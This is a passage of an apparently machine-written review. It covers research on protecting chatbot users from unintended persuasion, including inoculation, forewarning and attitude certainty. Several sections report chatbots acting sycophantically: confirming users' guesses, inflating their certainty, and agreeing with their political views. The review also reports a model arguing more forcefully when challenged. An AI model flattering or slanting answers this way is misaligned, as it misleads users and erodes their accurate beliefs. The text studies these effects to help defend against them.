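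An inoculation message for people who support a city's congestion charge could start by warning them that a chatbot may give them a list of reasons against it, some of which will sound convincing if they have never thought about them before. The chatbot may not be trying to change their minds, but its answer may leave things out. The message could then present one of these reasons, that the charge is unfair to poorer people because a cleaner who drives to work pays the same £10 as a banker, which is a much bigger share of the cleaner's wages. It would accept that this is true of cleaners who drive, then explain that most people on low incomes in the city travel to the centre by bus, that buses run faster when there are fewer cars, and that the council will also spend the money on cheaper fares. Readers would see that they have to count bus passengers as well as drivers to find out whether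 poorer people lose overall. Finally, the message could have readers practise on a new argument by asking what they would need to know before believing that the charge will ruin the shops in the centre.

The opening paragraph supplies the threat without accusing anyone of manipulation. The next two supply the refutational preemption, a short version of a real objection followed by an answer that concedes what is true in it. The final question makes the inoculation active rather than passive. A technique-based version would leave out the congestion charge. It would explain that a list of true statements can mislead by covering only one group of people, give an example from another subject, and ask the reader to find the missing group in an example from a third subject.

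An issue-specific inoculation like this one depends heavily on its author, who has to know the facts about the city, foresee the objection and decide which view deserves protection. Someone else could write an equally honest message for residents who oppose the charge. If the reader had no view to begin with, the original message would just be an argument for the charge, because there would be no view to protect.

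### Later tests of the theory

Fransen and colleagues repeated the first inoculation experiment with 679 students from three Dutch universities. They used two truisms, about the benefits of antibiotics and the importance of investing in education. Students read an inoculation, a supportive essay or nothing, and an attack followed two to seven days later. Belief on a 15-point scale fell by 1.40 points in the inoculated group, 2.40 in the supportive group and 2.22 in the group that read nothing.

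Inoculation therefore reduced the fall by 0.82 points, or 37 percent. However, the researchers measured that fall from a rating students gave after reading the inoculation, when the inoculated group's rating was already slightly lower than that of the group that had read nothing. The difference could be chance, or reading the counterarguments may have weakened the belief a little. After the attack, the inoculated group's rating was only 0.60 points higher, which is 27 percent of the fall in the untreated group.

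The benefit was clear for education but not for antibiotics, where the difference from no treatment could be due to chance. The design also favoured inoculation, since McGuire and Papageorgis attacked each belief with the same arguments they had refuted.

Fransen and colleagues also tested McGuire's truisms on 56 students, and none of the truisms averaged 13 or more, their threshold for a truism. They suggest that people now meet more conflicting information and hold more varied views. If so, the unchallenged beliefs that the theory was designed for are now less common.

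The best-known summary of the wider evidence is John Banas and Stephen Rains's 2010 meta-analysis of inoculation experiments. According to Fransen and colleagues, it found an effect of *f* = 0.21 compared with no treatment and 0.11 compared with supportive messages. These correspond to Cohen's *d* values of about 0.4 and 0.2, because *f* is half of *d* when two groups are compared. Only about half of the studies made the comparison with supportive messages, although the theory depends on it. The meta-analysis also left out all of McGuire's experiments because they reported too few statistics.

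Banas and Rains also found that inoculation protected people against arguments it hadn't covered. This is more encouraging than McGuire's 1961 result, and a defence against chatbots would need this kind of protection. But their review came out in 2010, so it doesn't show how well the protection holds up when the source of the new arguments can respond to what the user says.

### Avoiding misinformation and resisting it

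A defence can keep people away from a misleading message or help them resist it once they have read it. *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, by Chun, Durbin and colleagues, reports an experiment that tested both effects on 3,007 Americans. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan led the experiment. Half the participants read an inoculation against fake experts, people who present themselves as authorities on subjects they know little about. It explained how the tobacco industry had used fake experts and warned that others were now using them in arguments about climate change and genetically modified food. The other half read an article about an airline.

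Participants then saw four headlines on each subject, two citing real experts and two citing fake ones, and chose the one they would click. The share choosing a reliable headline rose from 63.6 to 73.4 percent for climate change and from 57.3 to 61.3 percent for modified food. The improvement came almost entirely from avoiding fake experts. When asked about each headline separately, inoculated people were no more likely to click on three of the four reliable ones, and slightly less likely to click on the fourth, which cited 90 Nobel laureates. Chun and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken the laureates for more fake experts.

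The researchers then had everyone read a misleading article on one of the two subjects. Both articles used the tactic that the inoculation had just explained, describing petitions by supposed experts. Almost 93 percent of the inoculated participants could identify the tactic at the end of the study, yet the articles still made their beliefs less accurate. The inoculation had no statistically detectable effect on how much accuracy they lost.

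The inoculation may still have given people some protection. On a four-point accuracy scale, the climate article lowered scores by 0.087 points without inoculation and 0.054 with it. The food article lowered them by 0.115 and 0.064. The effects were therefore 38 and 44 percent smaller with inoculation, close to the 37 percent reduction in the Dutch replication. But the articles had such small effects that even 3,007 people were too few to measure the reduction precisely, and the results are compatible with anything from complete protection to a slight worsening. The clearer finding is that people can recognise a tactic and still be influenced by it.

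The improvement in choosing headlines would help chatbot users less than newspaper readers, who can use headlines to reject a source before reading it. Someone who asks a chatbot a question has already picked the source, and the answer may mix good and bad material without sources for each claim. Chatbot users must then rely mostly on resisting what they read, and this inoculation's effect on that resistance was uncertain.

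### Inoculation by chatbot

A chatbot can also deliver an inoculation and, unlike a written message, could adapt it to each person. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a chatbot on GPT-4o. It presented misconceptions as if they were true and then guided people towards disproving them. For example, if someone said that the harm from brushing depended on the toothpaste, it asked how they could find out which toothpastes were abrasive. It usually held back the answer so that people would look for evidence themselves.

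The researchers recruited 65 people and excluded four who failed an attention check. The remaining 61 each took four lessons, on exercise, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. Each lesson used a different method: talking to the chatbot, reading a supportive essay, researching and writing refutations, or doing nothing. The researchers rotated which method went with which subject. Each lesson ended with a persuasive piece of misinformation.

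| Method | Change in certainty after the misinformation (15-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | −0.50 |
| Writing | −1.62 |
| Reading | −1.80 |
| None | −2.18 |

The statistical support for the chatbot's apparently large advantage over the other methods is weak. A test comparing the chatbot, reading, writing and doing nothing found no significant difference. In direct comparisons, the chatbot did better than doing nothing but not clearly better than reading or writing. None of the three methods was distinguishable from doing nothing in a model that accounted for differences between people and subjects.

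The headline claim, that the chatbot outperformed reading and writing, comes from an analysis that adjusted for how easily each person was swayed without any treatment. This is puzzling, because the adjustment subtracts the same baseline from a person's chatbot and reading results, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. If someone lost 3 points with no treatment, 2 with reading and 1 with the chatbot, the chatbot is 1 point better with or without the adjustment. Some other part of the analysis, such as which outliers the researchers removed, must therefore have changed the result.

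Certainty also fell least with reading when measured from the start of the lesson instead of from just before the misinformation. It fell by 0.54 points, compared with 1.35 for the chatbot, although those differences weren't clear either. The experiment shows that people will go through an inoculation with a chatbot, but not that this works better than an essay. It may also have underestimated all three methods, because the misinformation followed immediately and McGuire's theory predicts more protection after a delay.

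Szabó and colleagues noticed that their chatbot was supposed to make people feel that their belief was under attack, but was also plainly there to help them, which weakened the threat. They propose using two chatbots, one to attack the belief and the other to help the user defend it.

### Whether people argue back

Inoculation protects people only if they use the defences it gives them. In studies that Tomaino and S. Jung published in 2026 in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, participants argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI. Tomaino's explanation is that when another person contradicts us, we defend our view partly to change their mind, and we lose that reason if we think the other side can't be persuaded.

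If this explanation is right, an inoculation that would work against an essay could fail against a chatbot. But McGuire's students had nobody to argue with either. They resisted the attack by what they thought while reading it, even though readers of an essay know they can't change the author's mind. A user who types no objection to a chatbot may also be rejecting its answer privately. The participants who argued less were also persuaded more, which suggests that many of them weren't privately rejecting what they were told, but neither result shows what people would do after an inoculation. An experiment that inoculated people and then varied whether they believed they were talking to an AI would test this directly.

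An inoculation could also tell people that the point of objecting is to test the answer, not to convince the chatbot. In Szabó and colleagues' experiment, people usually disagreed when the chatbot presented a misconception, so they will argue with an AI when the task calls for it. But they already thought those claims were false, and the researchers were paying them.

Arguing back may also lead a chatbot to argue more forcefully. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants tried to check a language model's suggestions on a business case. The model argued more strongly for its original answer as they challenged it harder. The consultants wanted help with a decision, so the study is closer to unintended persuasion than most experiments are. Other chatbots change their answers too easily when challenged, and a user can't tell from either response whether the original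 answer was right. Advice to argue back should therefore include checking the answer against another source.

### Arguments that nobody has refuted

McGuire's attacks each contained two arguments, so a defence could refute everything the student was about to read. A chatbot's answer contains many more. UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) reports that in one comparison GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader and made more arguments. The inoculation for the congestion charge answers a point about low-income drivers, but the chatbot could also raise delivery costs, traffic just outside the charging zone, carers who visit elderly relatives and the price of the cameras.

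In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), a conversation moved attitudes by 9.4 points on average, and each extra factual claim was associated with another 0.30 points. If each claim really adds that much, an inoculation that perfectly refuted two claims would reduce the effect by only about 0.6 points, or roughly 6 percent.

McGuire's most useful result for this problem is that both defences together prevented about half of the drop in belief when the attacking arguments were new. This suggests that an inoculation against chatbots should also give people good reasons for their own view, which they can use against objections they have never seen. However, McGuire tested beliefs that were truisms against a fixed essay, whereas a chatbot could attack the supporting reasons as soon as the user raised them.

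On many subjects, the user also has no view to defend. A student who asks about a strike in 1919 probably doesn't hold an opinion that an inoculation could protect. Much unintended persuasion may happen in such cases, where the AI supplies a first opinion instead of changing an existing one. Only a technique-based defence could help there, since it doesn't depend on what the person already believes.

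### Tricks and facts

Technique-based inoculation avoids the need to predict arguments, but it has to teach the right techniques. Existing versions warn about fake experts, emotional language, scapegoating and false choices between two options. These are common in propaganda but much rarer in ordinary chatbot answers, which persuade largely by the number of facts they contain. UBC also attributes GPT-4's success partly to practical help, such as recommending particular vegan brands to someone considering a change of diet. A user taught to look for manipulative techniques could correctly find none in that advice.

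Selective evidence is the trick that best fits AI persuasion, but it is harder to teach. Readers can see a fake expert in the text, but to notice missing evidence they would have to know the subject so well that they would hardly have needed to ask. An inoculation could instead teach a habit that doesn't depend on knowledge of the subject, such as asking the chatbot for the strongest case on the other side. This would help with an answer slanted by accident, but less against a chatbot with hidden instructions, which could supply a weak version of the opposing case.

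Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes that people should learn by experiencing AI failures in small doses. In Komissarov's course, students start with creative tasks, where mistakes do little harm, and move on to tasks where facts and personal values matter. They encounter invented references and a chatbot that agrees with whatever they say, and they learn when to accept an answer, check it or ask a human expert. The proposal is unusual because it directly addresses unintended influence. Komissarov points out that the AI in these cases isn't trying to manipulate anyone, and that the aim is to build a new skill rather than protect an old belief.

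The proposal is untested, and the only evidence for it so far is informal observations of students. The comparison with McGuire is also loose. Komissarov treats telling people that AI makes things up as a supportive defence, and concludes from McGuire's results that experience should protect them better. But a supportive defence gives reasons for a belief someone already holds, whereas telling people about AI errors is closer to a forewarning. McGuire's students also gained their protection by reading a refutation, without first being fooled. The classic experiments therefore don't show that experience teaches people more than warnings do, although it may well do so.

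Issue-specific inoculation is even less suited to sycophancy, because it helps people keep their existing beliefs, and a person whose chatbot always agrees with them needs help to question theirs. McGuire's theory does suggest how such a chatbot might affect its users. By supplying reasons for their views and few against them, it would recreate the germ-free environment and deliver a supportive defence every day. In the 1961 experiment, students given that defence believed the truism more strongly than any other group, but after an attack their belief fell almost to the level of students who had read nothing.

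## Attitude certainty and when it protects a belief

Attitude certainty is how sure a person is of an attitude. People who are sure of a view tend to be harder to talk out of it, so making chatbot users surer of what they already think might protect them. But certainty protects false beliefs as well as true ones, and chatbots that agree with their users already make those users more certain. Most research on certainty also predates chatbots and used messages that openly argued for a position, so it applies only loosely to influence that nobody intended.

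### Clarity and correctness

In 2007 the psychologists John Petrocelli, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker divided attitude certainty into clarity and correctness. Clarity is the sense of knowing what your attitude is, and correctness is the sense that it is the right one. A juror may know that they lean towards acquittal and still doubt whether they should. Stating a view repeatedly can raise clarity, while hearing that other people share it can raise correctness. A conversation with an agreeable chatbot could plausibly do both, because users put their view into words and then read that it is a good one.

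*Attitude Certainty and Conflict Style* reports four studies of how people deal with others who disagree with them. In the first, people who felt that their attitude was correct tended to send more competitive messages, but being clear about what their attitude was did not predict this. A defence that made chatbot users feel more correct might therefore make them worse at discussing the subject with other people. Helping them work out what they think seems safer, but most chatbot studies ask a single question about confidence, so they can't show whether correctness or clarity changed.

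### What resisting a message does to certainty

McGuire studied how to prepare people for an attack on their beliefs, and in 2002 Tormala and Richard Petty studied how resisting an attack affects people's certainty. The participants were students who read a message in favour of compulsory comprehensive exams at their own university, a policy they could be expected to dislike. The researchers led some to believe that the message was strong and others that it was weak. Students who resisted a message they thought was strong became surer of their original view, but those who thought it was weak did not.

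In a later book chapter, Tormala and Petty explain this by what people infer from their own resistance. Resisting a strong case suggests that your view is right, but resisting a weak one doesn't show that you could have resisted a better one. Students who believed the message was strong also thought they had argued against it more successfully, although their counterarguments were no better. Their extra certainty made their attitudes more predictive of their intentions and more resistant to a later message.

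This is hard to reconcile with inoculation, which uses a weakened argument. If people can tell that the argument is weak, refuting it shouldn't make them more certain of their belief. Inoculation could still work by giving them a reason and a means to defend the belief, but certainty would then explain little of its effect.

People can also resist a message but come away less sure of their own view. In a 2003 experiment, Tormala and Petty asked students to list counterarguments to the exam proposal. A computer then told each student, at random, that their counterarguments were strong or weak compared with other students'. The message didn't change attitudes on average. But students who were told their counterarguments were weak became less certain of their attitudes, while the others' certainty stayed at about 7 on a nine-point scale.

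The researchers also asked students how many phone calls they would make to promote the exam policy. Attitudes correlated with these intentions at 0.42 among students who thought they had argued well and 0.16 among those who thought they had argued badly. The reported significance level implies fewer than 30 people in the second group, so the gap between the correlations could easily be chance. Tormala, Petty and Joshua Clarkson published a fuller set of four experiments in 2006, in which people who thought they had resisted badly also became more vulnerable to the next message.

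People who argue with a chatbot are likely to feel that they have resisted its arguments badly, because it answers every objection immediately and with more facts than they have available. This was enough to beat champion debaters. Someone could finish such a conversation with the same opinion but less confidence in it, and a study that measured only attitudes would record no effect.

Trying and failing to resist a persuasive message may be worse than not trying to resist it. Tormala and Petty describe research by Rucker and Petty in which people who tried to argue against a very convincing message, and were persuaded anyway, became surer of their new view than people who had changed their minds as much after thinking about the message more objectively. Presumably they concluded that a case they couldn't fault must be a good one. Advising people to argue back against chatbots could therefore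 make them surer of a chatbot's claims if it persuades them anyway.

The effect of successful resistance on certainty also depends on narrow conditions. In further experiments, Tormala and Petty found the effect mainly when people thought hard about the message and when they considered its source an expert. Above all, people must notice that they have resisted something. A user who reads a slightly slanted summary doesn't see it as an attack, so even if the slant fails to change their mind, they gain no confidence from having resisted it.

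### Does certainty make people harder to persuade?

There is little evidence that certainty itself causes resistance to persuasion, despite the idea's popularity. DeAngelis (2012), in *Attitude-Relevant Thought, Attitude Certainty, and Resistance to Persuasion*, found only one earlier study that had tested it, the last experiment in Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007). The researchers told students that either most or few other students shared their attitude, then gave them a message against it. Students who believed that most others agreed felt more correct and more certain, and they changed their attitudes less.

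DeAngelis objects that the feedback changed more than certainty. Students who thought they were in a small minority could assume that the message expressed the majority's opinion, and may simply have followed the majority. To avoid this, DeAngelis tried to raise certainty by having some students think about the topic while others thought about something unrelated. A week later, some students in each group read a persuasive message. Thinking about the topic did not make students surer, so the experiment did not create the difference in certainty it was meant to test. Students' existing certainty also did not predict how much the message changed their attitudes, although there was some evidence that surer students were less likely to change at all.

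In *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008), Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker report three experiments in which raising certainty made attitudes more resistant to persuasion when people's feelings were all on one side, but less resistant when people were ambivalent. They propose that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already has. For example, a resident who sees only benefits in a congestion charge becomes harder to persuade as their certainty rises, while one who is torn between cleaner air and the cost to low-paid drivers becomes surer that both considerations matter, and so more open to a new argument.

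On many political questions, both sides have real drawbacks, so a campaign to raise certainty would probably make some of its audience easier to persuade. Its designers would need to identify ambivalent people before treating anyone. Confidence was linked to resistance in Jones and colleagues' experiments with an unreliable AI assistant, but this doesn't settle whether certainty itself protects people, because students who were confident in an answer may also have known more about it.

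### Why AI lowers confidence in some studies and raises it in others

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which 1,968 people talked to GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned GPT-4 to strengthen people's views, weaken them or talk about something non-political. Sevi and Mekik, in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, describe what appears to be the same experiment. They report that confidence fell by about 4 percentage points after three rounds of conversation, and make the softer claim that GPT-4 lowered confidence "more reliably" than it raised it.

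Sevi and Mekik's sample contains 1,293 people who answered both surveys, the second 10 to 21 days after the conversation. If the experiments are the same, about a third of participants dropped out before the second survey. The finding that the effect lasted up to 21 days therefore depends on whether the people who came back were similar to those who didn't.

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, found the opposite in a Hebrew-language experiment with 200 people. Participants answered five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. Some then discussed the questions with GPT-4 or another person on the messaging app Telegram. Others read paragraphs written by GPT-4 or a person. Everyone then answered the questions again.

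People who talked to GPT-4 changed 19.2 percent of their answers, and their average confidence rose. Across the whole experiment, confidence rose about as much for answers that people kept as for answers they changed. Reading GPT-4's paragraphs did not clearly raise confidence, but its effect on confidence wasn't reliably different from that of talking to GPT-4.

The results may differ partly because the two teams made different comparisons. Havin and Kleinman had no group that answered the questions twice without talking to an AI, and people may grow more confident just from considering a question again. The other experiment had a control group that talked to GPT-4 about something else. Havin and Kleinman also treated each person's five answers as separate observations, which makes the evidence for a rise in confidence look stronger than it is.

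The two experiments also used GPT-4 differently. Havin and Kleinman randomised its opinions, so it would have agreed with people about half the time, and they don't report whether confidence rose more after agreement. A third possibility is that "confidence" covers two different things. Suppose someone is 7 out of 10 sure that the food tax is a good idea, and GPT-4 persuades them to be 8 out of 10 sure that it is a bad one. They are now a point more confident in their answer but far less confident in their original view. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) avoids this confusion by counting people who reverse their stance separately from those who keep it but become less certain.

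Conlon and Schwardmann's controlled experiment on everyday decisions supports the distinction. After talking to an ordinary chatbot, people were surer that they had made the best choice than when they decided without one, by 0.14 standard deviations on questions with a right answer and 0.12 on matters of preference. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people became surer of their initial leaning. A conversation can therefore weaken someone's old view and still leave them more confident in the view they end up with.

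This is only a partial explanation, because about four-fifths of the answers in the Hebrew conversations stayed the same. It also doesn't explain why GPT-4 couldn't strengthen people's political views when it tried. Participants may have had little room to become surer, a problem that Tormala and Petty also suspected in their 2003 experiment. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes four experiments with 3,996 Americans who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Chatbots that argued for the theories could raise belief in them, so AI can strengthen a belief that starts out weak. People often consult chatbots about subjects they are unsure of, so a weakening effect found on familiar political issues may not be typical of ordinary use.

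### How agreement produces false certainty

Sycophancy can make even a perfectly rational person too sure of themselves. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* illustrates this with a game in which players see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to work out the rule behind them. Suppose a player thinks two rules are equally likely: "any three even numbers" and "even numbers that go up by two". The player favours the narrower rule and mentions it to a chatbot, which offers 8-10-12 as another example.

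Far fewer sequences fit the narrow rule, so each of them is more likely to appear if that rule is true. Suppose 8-10-12 is ten times as likely. By Bayes' rule, which multiplies the existing odds by the relative likelihood of the new evidence, the odds in favour of the narrow rule rise from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of 91 percent. A second such example raises them to 100:1, or 99 percent. But the chatbot chose those examples because they matched the player's guess, and would have chosen them whichever rule was true. They are therefore not evidence for either rule, and the odds should still be 1:1.

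The paper's general proof covers any number of possible rules. Averaged over many players, the chatbot's example doesn't change belief in any rule, so the group learns nothing. But each player who keeps receiving examples that fit their guess becomes more and more convinced of it. This happens even to players who are neither vain nor biased, as long as they assume that the examples are a fair sample.

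The researchers then had 557 people play three rounds with GPT-5.1. The true rule was "any three even numbers". In each round, people guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right, and received a new sequence.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| By default, with no instructions on which to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
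| To confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The default chatbot left people slightly more confident and almost always wrong. It did no better than a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses. People given random sequences became much less confident, but nearly five times as many found the rule. More people in the random group than in the others gave no final confidence rating, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

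This experiment comes closer than most to testing unintended influence, because nobody told the default chatbot to persuade or flatter anyone. But the task was a number game with nothing at stake. People care more about their politics and have other sources of information on it, so the effect could be weaker or stronger there.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues tested political attitudes in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with an ordinary GPT-4o, a version that affirmed their views or a version that questioned them, while a control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration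 and universal healthcare. Sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the reverse.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Chatbots agreed or disagreed with people, either with or without giving facts. One-sided facts drove the increases in extremity and certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of supporting arguments in a conversation predicted its effect on decisions better than the chatbot's agreement did, and that flattery was the weakest predictor. Removing a chatbot's compliments would therefore make it less pleasant and do little to reduce its influence.

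Users would also find it hard to correct for the bias, since Rathje's participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and saw them as unbiased, while seeing the disagreeable ones as highly biased. But people don't necessarily want as much agreement as possible. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. It also raised their certainty more than the ordinary chatbot did, while apparently improving their accuracy less.

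*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, and looks at personal conflicts rather than politics. People discussed real conflicts with others in their lives. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the comparison was with a chatbot designed to resist agreeing, so the results don't show whether people ended up more certain than if they had consulted no one.

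A chatbot can also preserve an error just by failing to correct it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices took a quiz before and after solving problems with a chatbot's help. A less sycophantic chatbot changed more of their wrong beliefs to correct or neutral ones than a highly sycophantic one did.

Not every experiment finds harm. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) had people in the UK research factual questions on political issues. Telling the chatbot to be sycophantic or persuasive made no difference to what they came to believe. This may be because someone who looks up a fact gives the chatbot little to agree with, whereas Rathje's and Cheng's participants had all taken a side. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave three models the same content either as a question or as a statement of someone's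 view, and the questions drew almost no sycophancy, unlike the statements. This suggests that users could avoid some of the problem by asking whether a view is right without revealing that they hold it.

### Making users surer of themselves

Suppose a training programme made people surer of their beliefs, and this halved a chatbot's influence on them. Whether the training helped would depend on how often the chatbot was right. Imagine 100 people, 60 with a true belief and 40 with a false one. Without the training, a mostly accurate chatbot corrects 12 people and misleads 4, so 68 end up right. With the training, the chatbot corrects 6 and misleads 2, so only 64 end up right. If the chatbot instead misled 12 untrained people and corrected 4, the training would raise the number who end up right from 52 to 56.

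The training would therefore help only people who know more than the chatbot, and people can't easily tell when they do. For ordinary chatbots, the evidence suggests it would often do harm. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the default chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a right answer. The same certainty would also have protected the conspiracy beliefs that a fact-giving AI reduced in *Just the Facts*.

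This objection has less force for values. Nobody can count how many people are "right" about how much inequality is acceptable, and someone might reasonably want to keep hundreds of slanted answers from eroding a considered view. But raising certainty would do nothing about sycophancy, which also strengthens the views people already hold. The people who most need protection from an agreeable chatbot are already too sure, and more certainty would make it harder for friends, doctors or a better chatbot to change their minds. It could also lead them to state their views instead of asking questions, which invites more agreement from the chatbot.

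Psychologists raised certainty in these experiments largely by deceiving people about how many others agreed with them or how strong an argument was. An honest public programme couldn't do that. It could tell people the true level of agreement, but this would make members of a minority less certain, whether or not they were right.

Certainty may not even be necessary. Smith and colleagues' live alerts about manipulative tactics reduced belief change while leaving people's confidence where it was.

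### Certainty that rests on examining the arguments

A more defensible aim would be to make people surer only after they have examined the arguments on both sides. People who look hard for faults in a belief may discover that it is false, and if it is true and they find no faults, they have reason for some confidence in it.

People can feel they have examined a question when they haven't. DeAngelis cites research by Jamie Barden and Petty that links more extensive thought to greater certainty, but Barden and Petty themselves concluded that merely believing you have thought hard is enough to make you more certain. A long conversation with a sycophantic chatbot could easily create that belief. Rathje's participants thought that such chatbots were unbiased, and players in the number game had tested their guesses over three rounds, so both groups would have felt they had examined the question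 carefully.

Examining a belief justifies confidence in it only if the examination could have shown the belief to be wrong. The random sequences in the number game could contradict a wrong guess, and people's confidence fell when they did. The default chatbot's sequences rarely could, so the confidence they produced was little evidence that the guess was right. By this standard, a user has examined a belief only if some of the evidence was not chosen to fit what they already thought.

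*Just the Facts* offers tentative evidence that people who question their beliefs remain open to correction. Conspiracy believers were asked whether they had ever seriously considered that they might be wrong. The AI's facts reduced belief by an estimated 12.3 points among those who had considered this more than most, and by 8.3 points among those who had considered it less. The evidence for a difference is weak, and the first group may simply have had more doubts to begin with. But if habitually questioning a belief does make people easier to correct, it has the opposite effect to the one a certainty-based defence aims for.

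Doubt about the source may protect people better than confidence in their own view. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* simulates a user who knows that chatbots can be sycophantic. With each reply, this user updates their beliefs about both the subject and how sycophantic the chatbot is. If the chatbot agrees too often, the user can detect that its answers track what they say and discount those answers. The user may never learn the truth this way but at least stays uncertain. Milder sycophancy is harder to detect, and real people reason this way far less reliably than the simulated user.

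Nobody has yet tested whether certainty that comes from examining the arguments protects people from chatbots without also protecting their mistakes. An experiment could have one group work through the best arguments on both sides of a factual question while another discussed it with an agreeable chatbot until both groups were equally confident. Both groups would then talk to a chatbot that argued for either the truth or a falsehood. If examining the arguments has the proposed effect, the first group should resist the falsehood and still accept the truth.

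## Warning users before a conversation

Telling people that a chatbot may try to persuade them reduces its influence, probably by between a quarter and a half. Telling them only that they are talking to an AI makes almost no difference. Both findings come from chatbots instructed to persuade, whereas with unintended influence there would be no such instructions to warn users about.

### Why a warning helps people resist

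Forewarning means telling people that someone will try to persuade them, without giving them counterarguments. In McGuire's terms, it includes the threat without the refutation, so people have a motive to defend their view but must come up with the arguments themselves. A warning is much easier to write than an inoculation because nobody has to predict the chatbot's arguments or decide which view deserves protection.

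*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled 17 experiments that compared warned and unwarned people after both had received the same persuasive message. The warning came at most 15 minutes before the message, which always argued against what people already thought. Warned people ended up 0.38 standard deviations further from the message's position than unwarned people. That is about the same as the effect Banas and Rains found for inoculation, although inoculation experiments often leave days between the inoculation and the persuasive message. The message still had some effect on warned people. In seven experiments, those who received both the warning and the message ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to its position than people who received neither.

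The average hides large differences between situations.

| Situation | Effect of the warning on persuasion (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All 17 experiments | −0.38 |
| The topic affected people directly | −0.92 |
| The topic mattered little to them | −0.01 |
| People listed their thoughts after the warning | −0.64 |
| A task distracted them after the warning | +0.20 (could be chance) |

In several of these experiments, researchers told students about a new university policy and varied whether it would start immediately or in several years. Warnings had a large effect on students who would be subject to the policy and almost none on the others. Wood and Quinn conclude that a warning works by making people think of reasons for their own view and against the coming message. People who don't care about the topic, or who are busy with something else, don't do this thinking.

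Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's 1977 experiments are among the clearest examples. They warned university students of a message on a topic that affected them, and had the students write down their thoughts before it arrived. In Wood and Quinn's analysis, these students moved away from the message's position, ending up about 0.75 standard deviations further from it than students who received neither a warning nor a message. In three experiments on topics that mattered to people, including one of Petty and Cacioppo's, warnings also worked better when people had between 2 and 10 minutes to think before the message began, whereas a chatbot answers within seconds.

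Another possible explanation is that people resent being pushed and resist to assert their independence. If so, warnings that mention an intention to persuade should work best. But the effects were similar, at 0.45 standard deviations for warnings that mentioned only the intention, 0.42 for those that gave only the topic and the position, and 0.39 for those that gave all three. This is mildly encouraging for unintended influence, because it suggests that a warning can work without mentioning an intention to persuade. But all these warnings at least implied that the message would oppose the person's view. A user about to ask a chatbot a neutral question would need a warning that gives the topic but not the position. Three experiments in the review used such warnings and found no clear effect, but they measured attitudes before any message arrived, so they don't show whether the warnings help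 people resist one. The review also excluded messages that gave arguments on both sides, as many ordinary chatbot answers do.

Warnings can also shift people's attitudes towards a message before they receive it. In a second set of 20 experiments, which measured attitudes after the warning but before any message, people moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they expected to hear. The shift was 0.71 when they expected an expert and about zero when they expected someone like themselves. Wood and Quinn think that people who expect to lose an argument change their position early to avoid feeling gullible later. The shift largely disappeared if the researchers cancelled the message, and people who received the message after a warning resisted it. The shift is therefore probably harmless, but it is a reason not to write warnings that dwell on how persuasive AI is. It also makes people's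 opinions straight after a warning a poor test of whether the warning will protect them.

A warning should help least when people have no arguments to draw on. McGuire and Papageorgis tested a warning in 1962 on unquestioned health beliefs, and Wood and Quinn put its effect at 0.02 standard deviations. The comparison included only 48 people, so the result could easily be chance, but it is what McGuire's theory predicts. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is likely to have few arguments too.

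### What people know about persuaders

Marketing researchers explain resistance to persuasion through what people know about persuaders. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) argued that earlier theories had ignored this knowledge, which covers persuaders' goals and tactics and ways of coping with them. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes it as people's familiarity with common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers want from them.

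Recognising a tactic can change how a person interprets a message. If a waiter recommends a wine and you then learn that staff earn a bonus for each bottle of it they sell, the recommendation starts to sound like a sales pitch, although the wine is no worse. A disclosure could have the same effect on a chatbot's answer. A list of facts about a congestion charge, for example, could stop looking like plain information once the reader learns that a campaign chose them.

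This account fits a campaign's chatbot better than an accidental slant. Friestad and Wright were writing about persuaders who have goals, but no one is trying to persuade the reader of a history summary that accidentally leans slightly to one side. Users could still learn, for example, that the system tends to leave out certain considerations. But warning them that an answer may be incomplete gives them less reason for suspicion than warning them that it is meant to change their minds, and it may not change how they read the answer.

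### A general warning about AI

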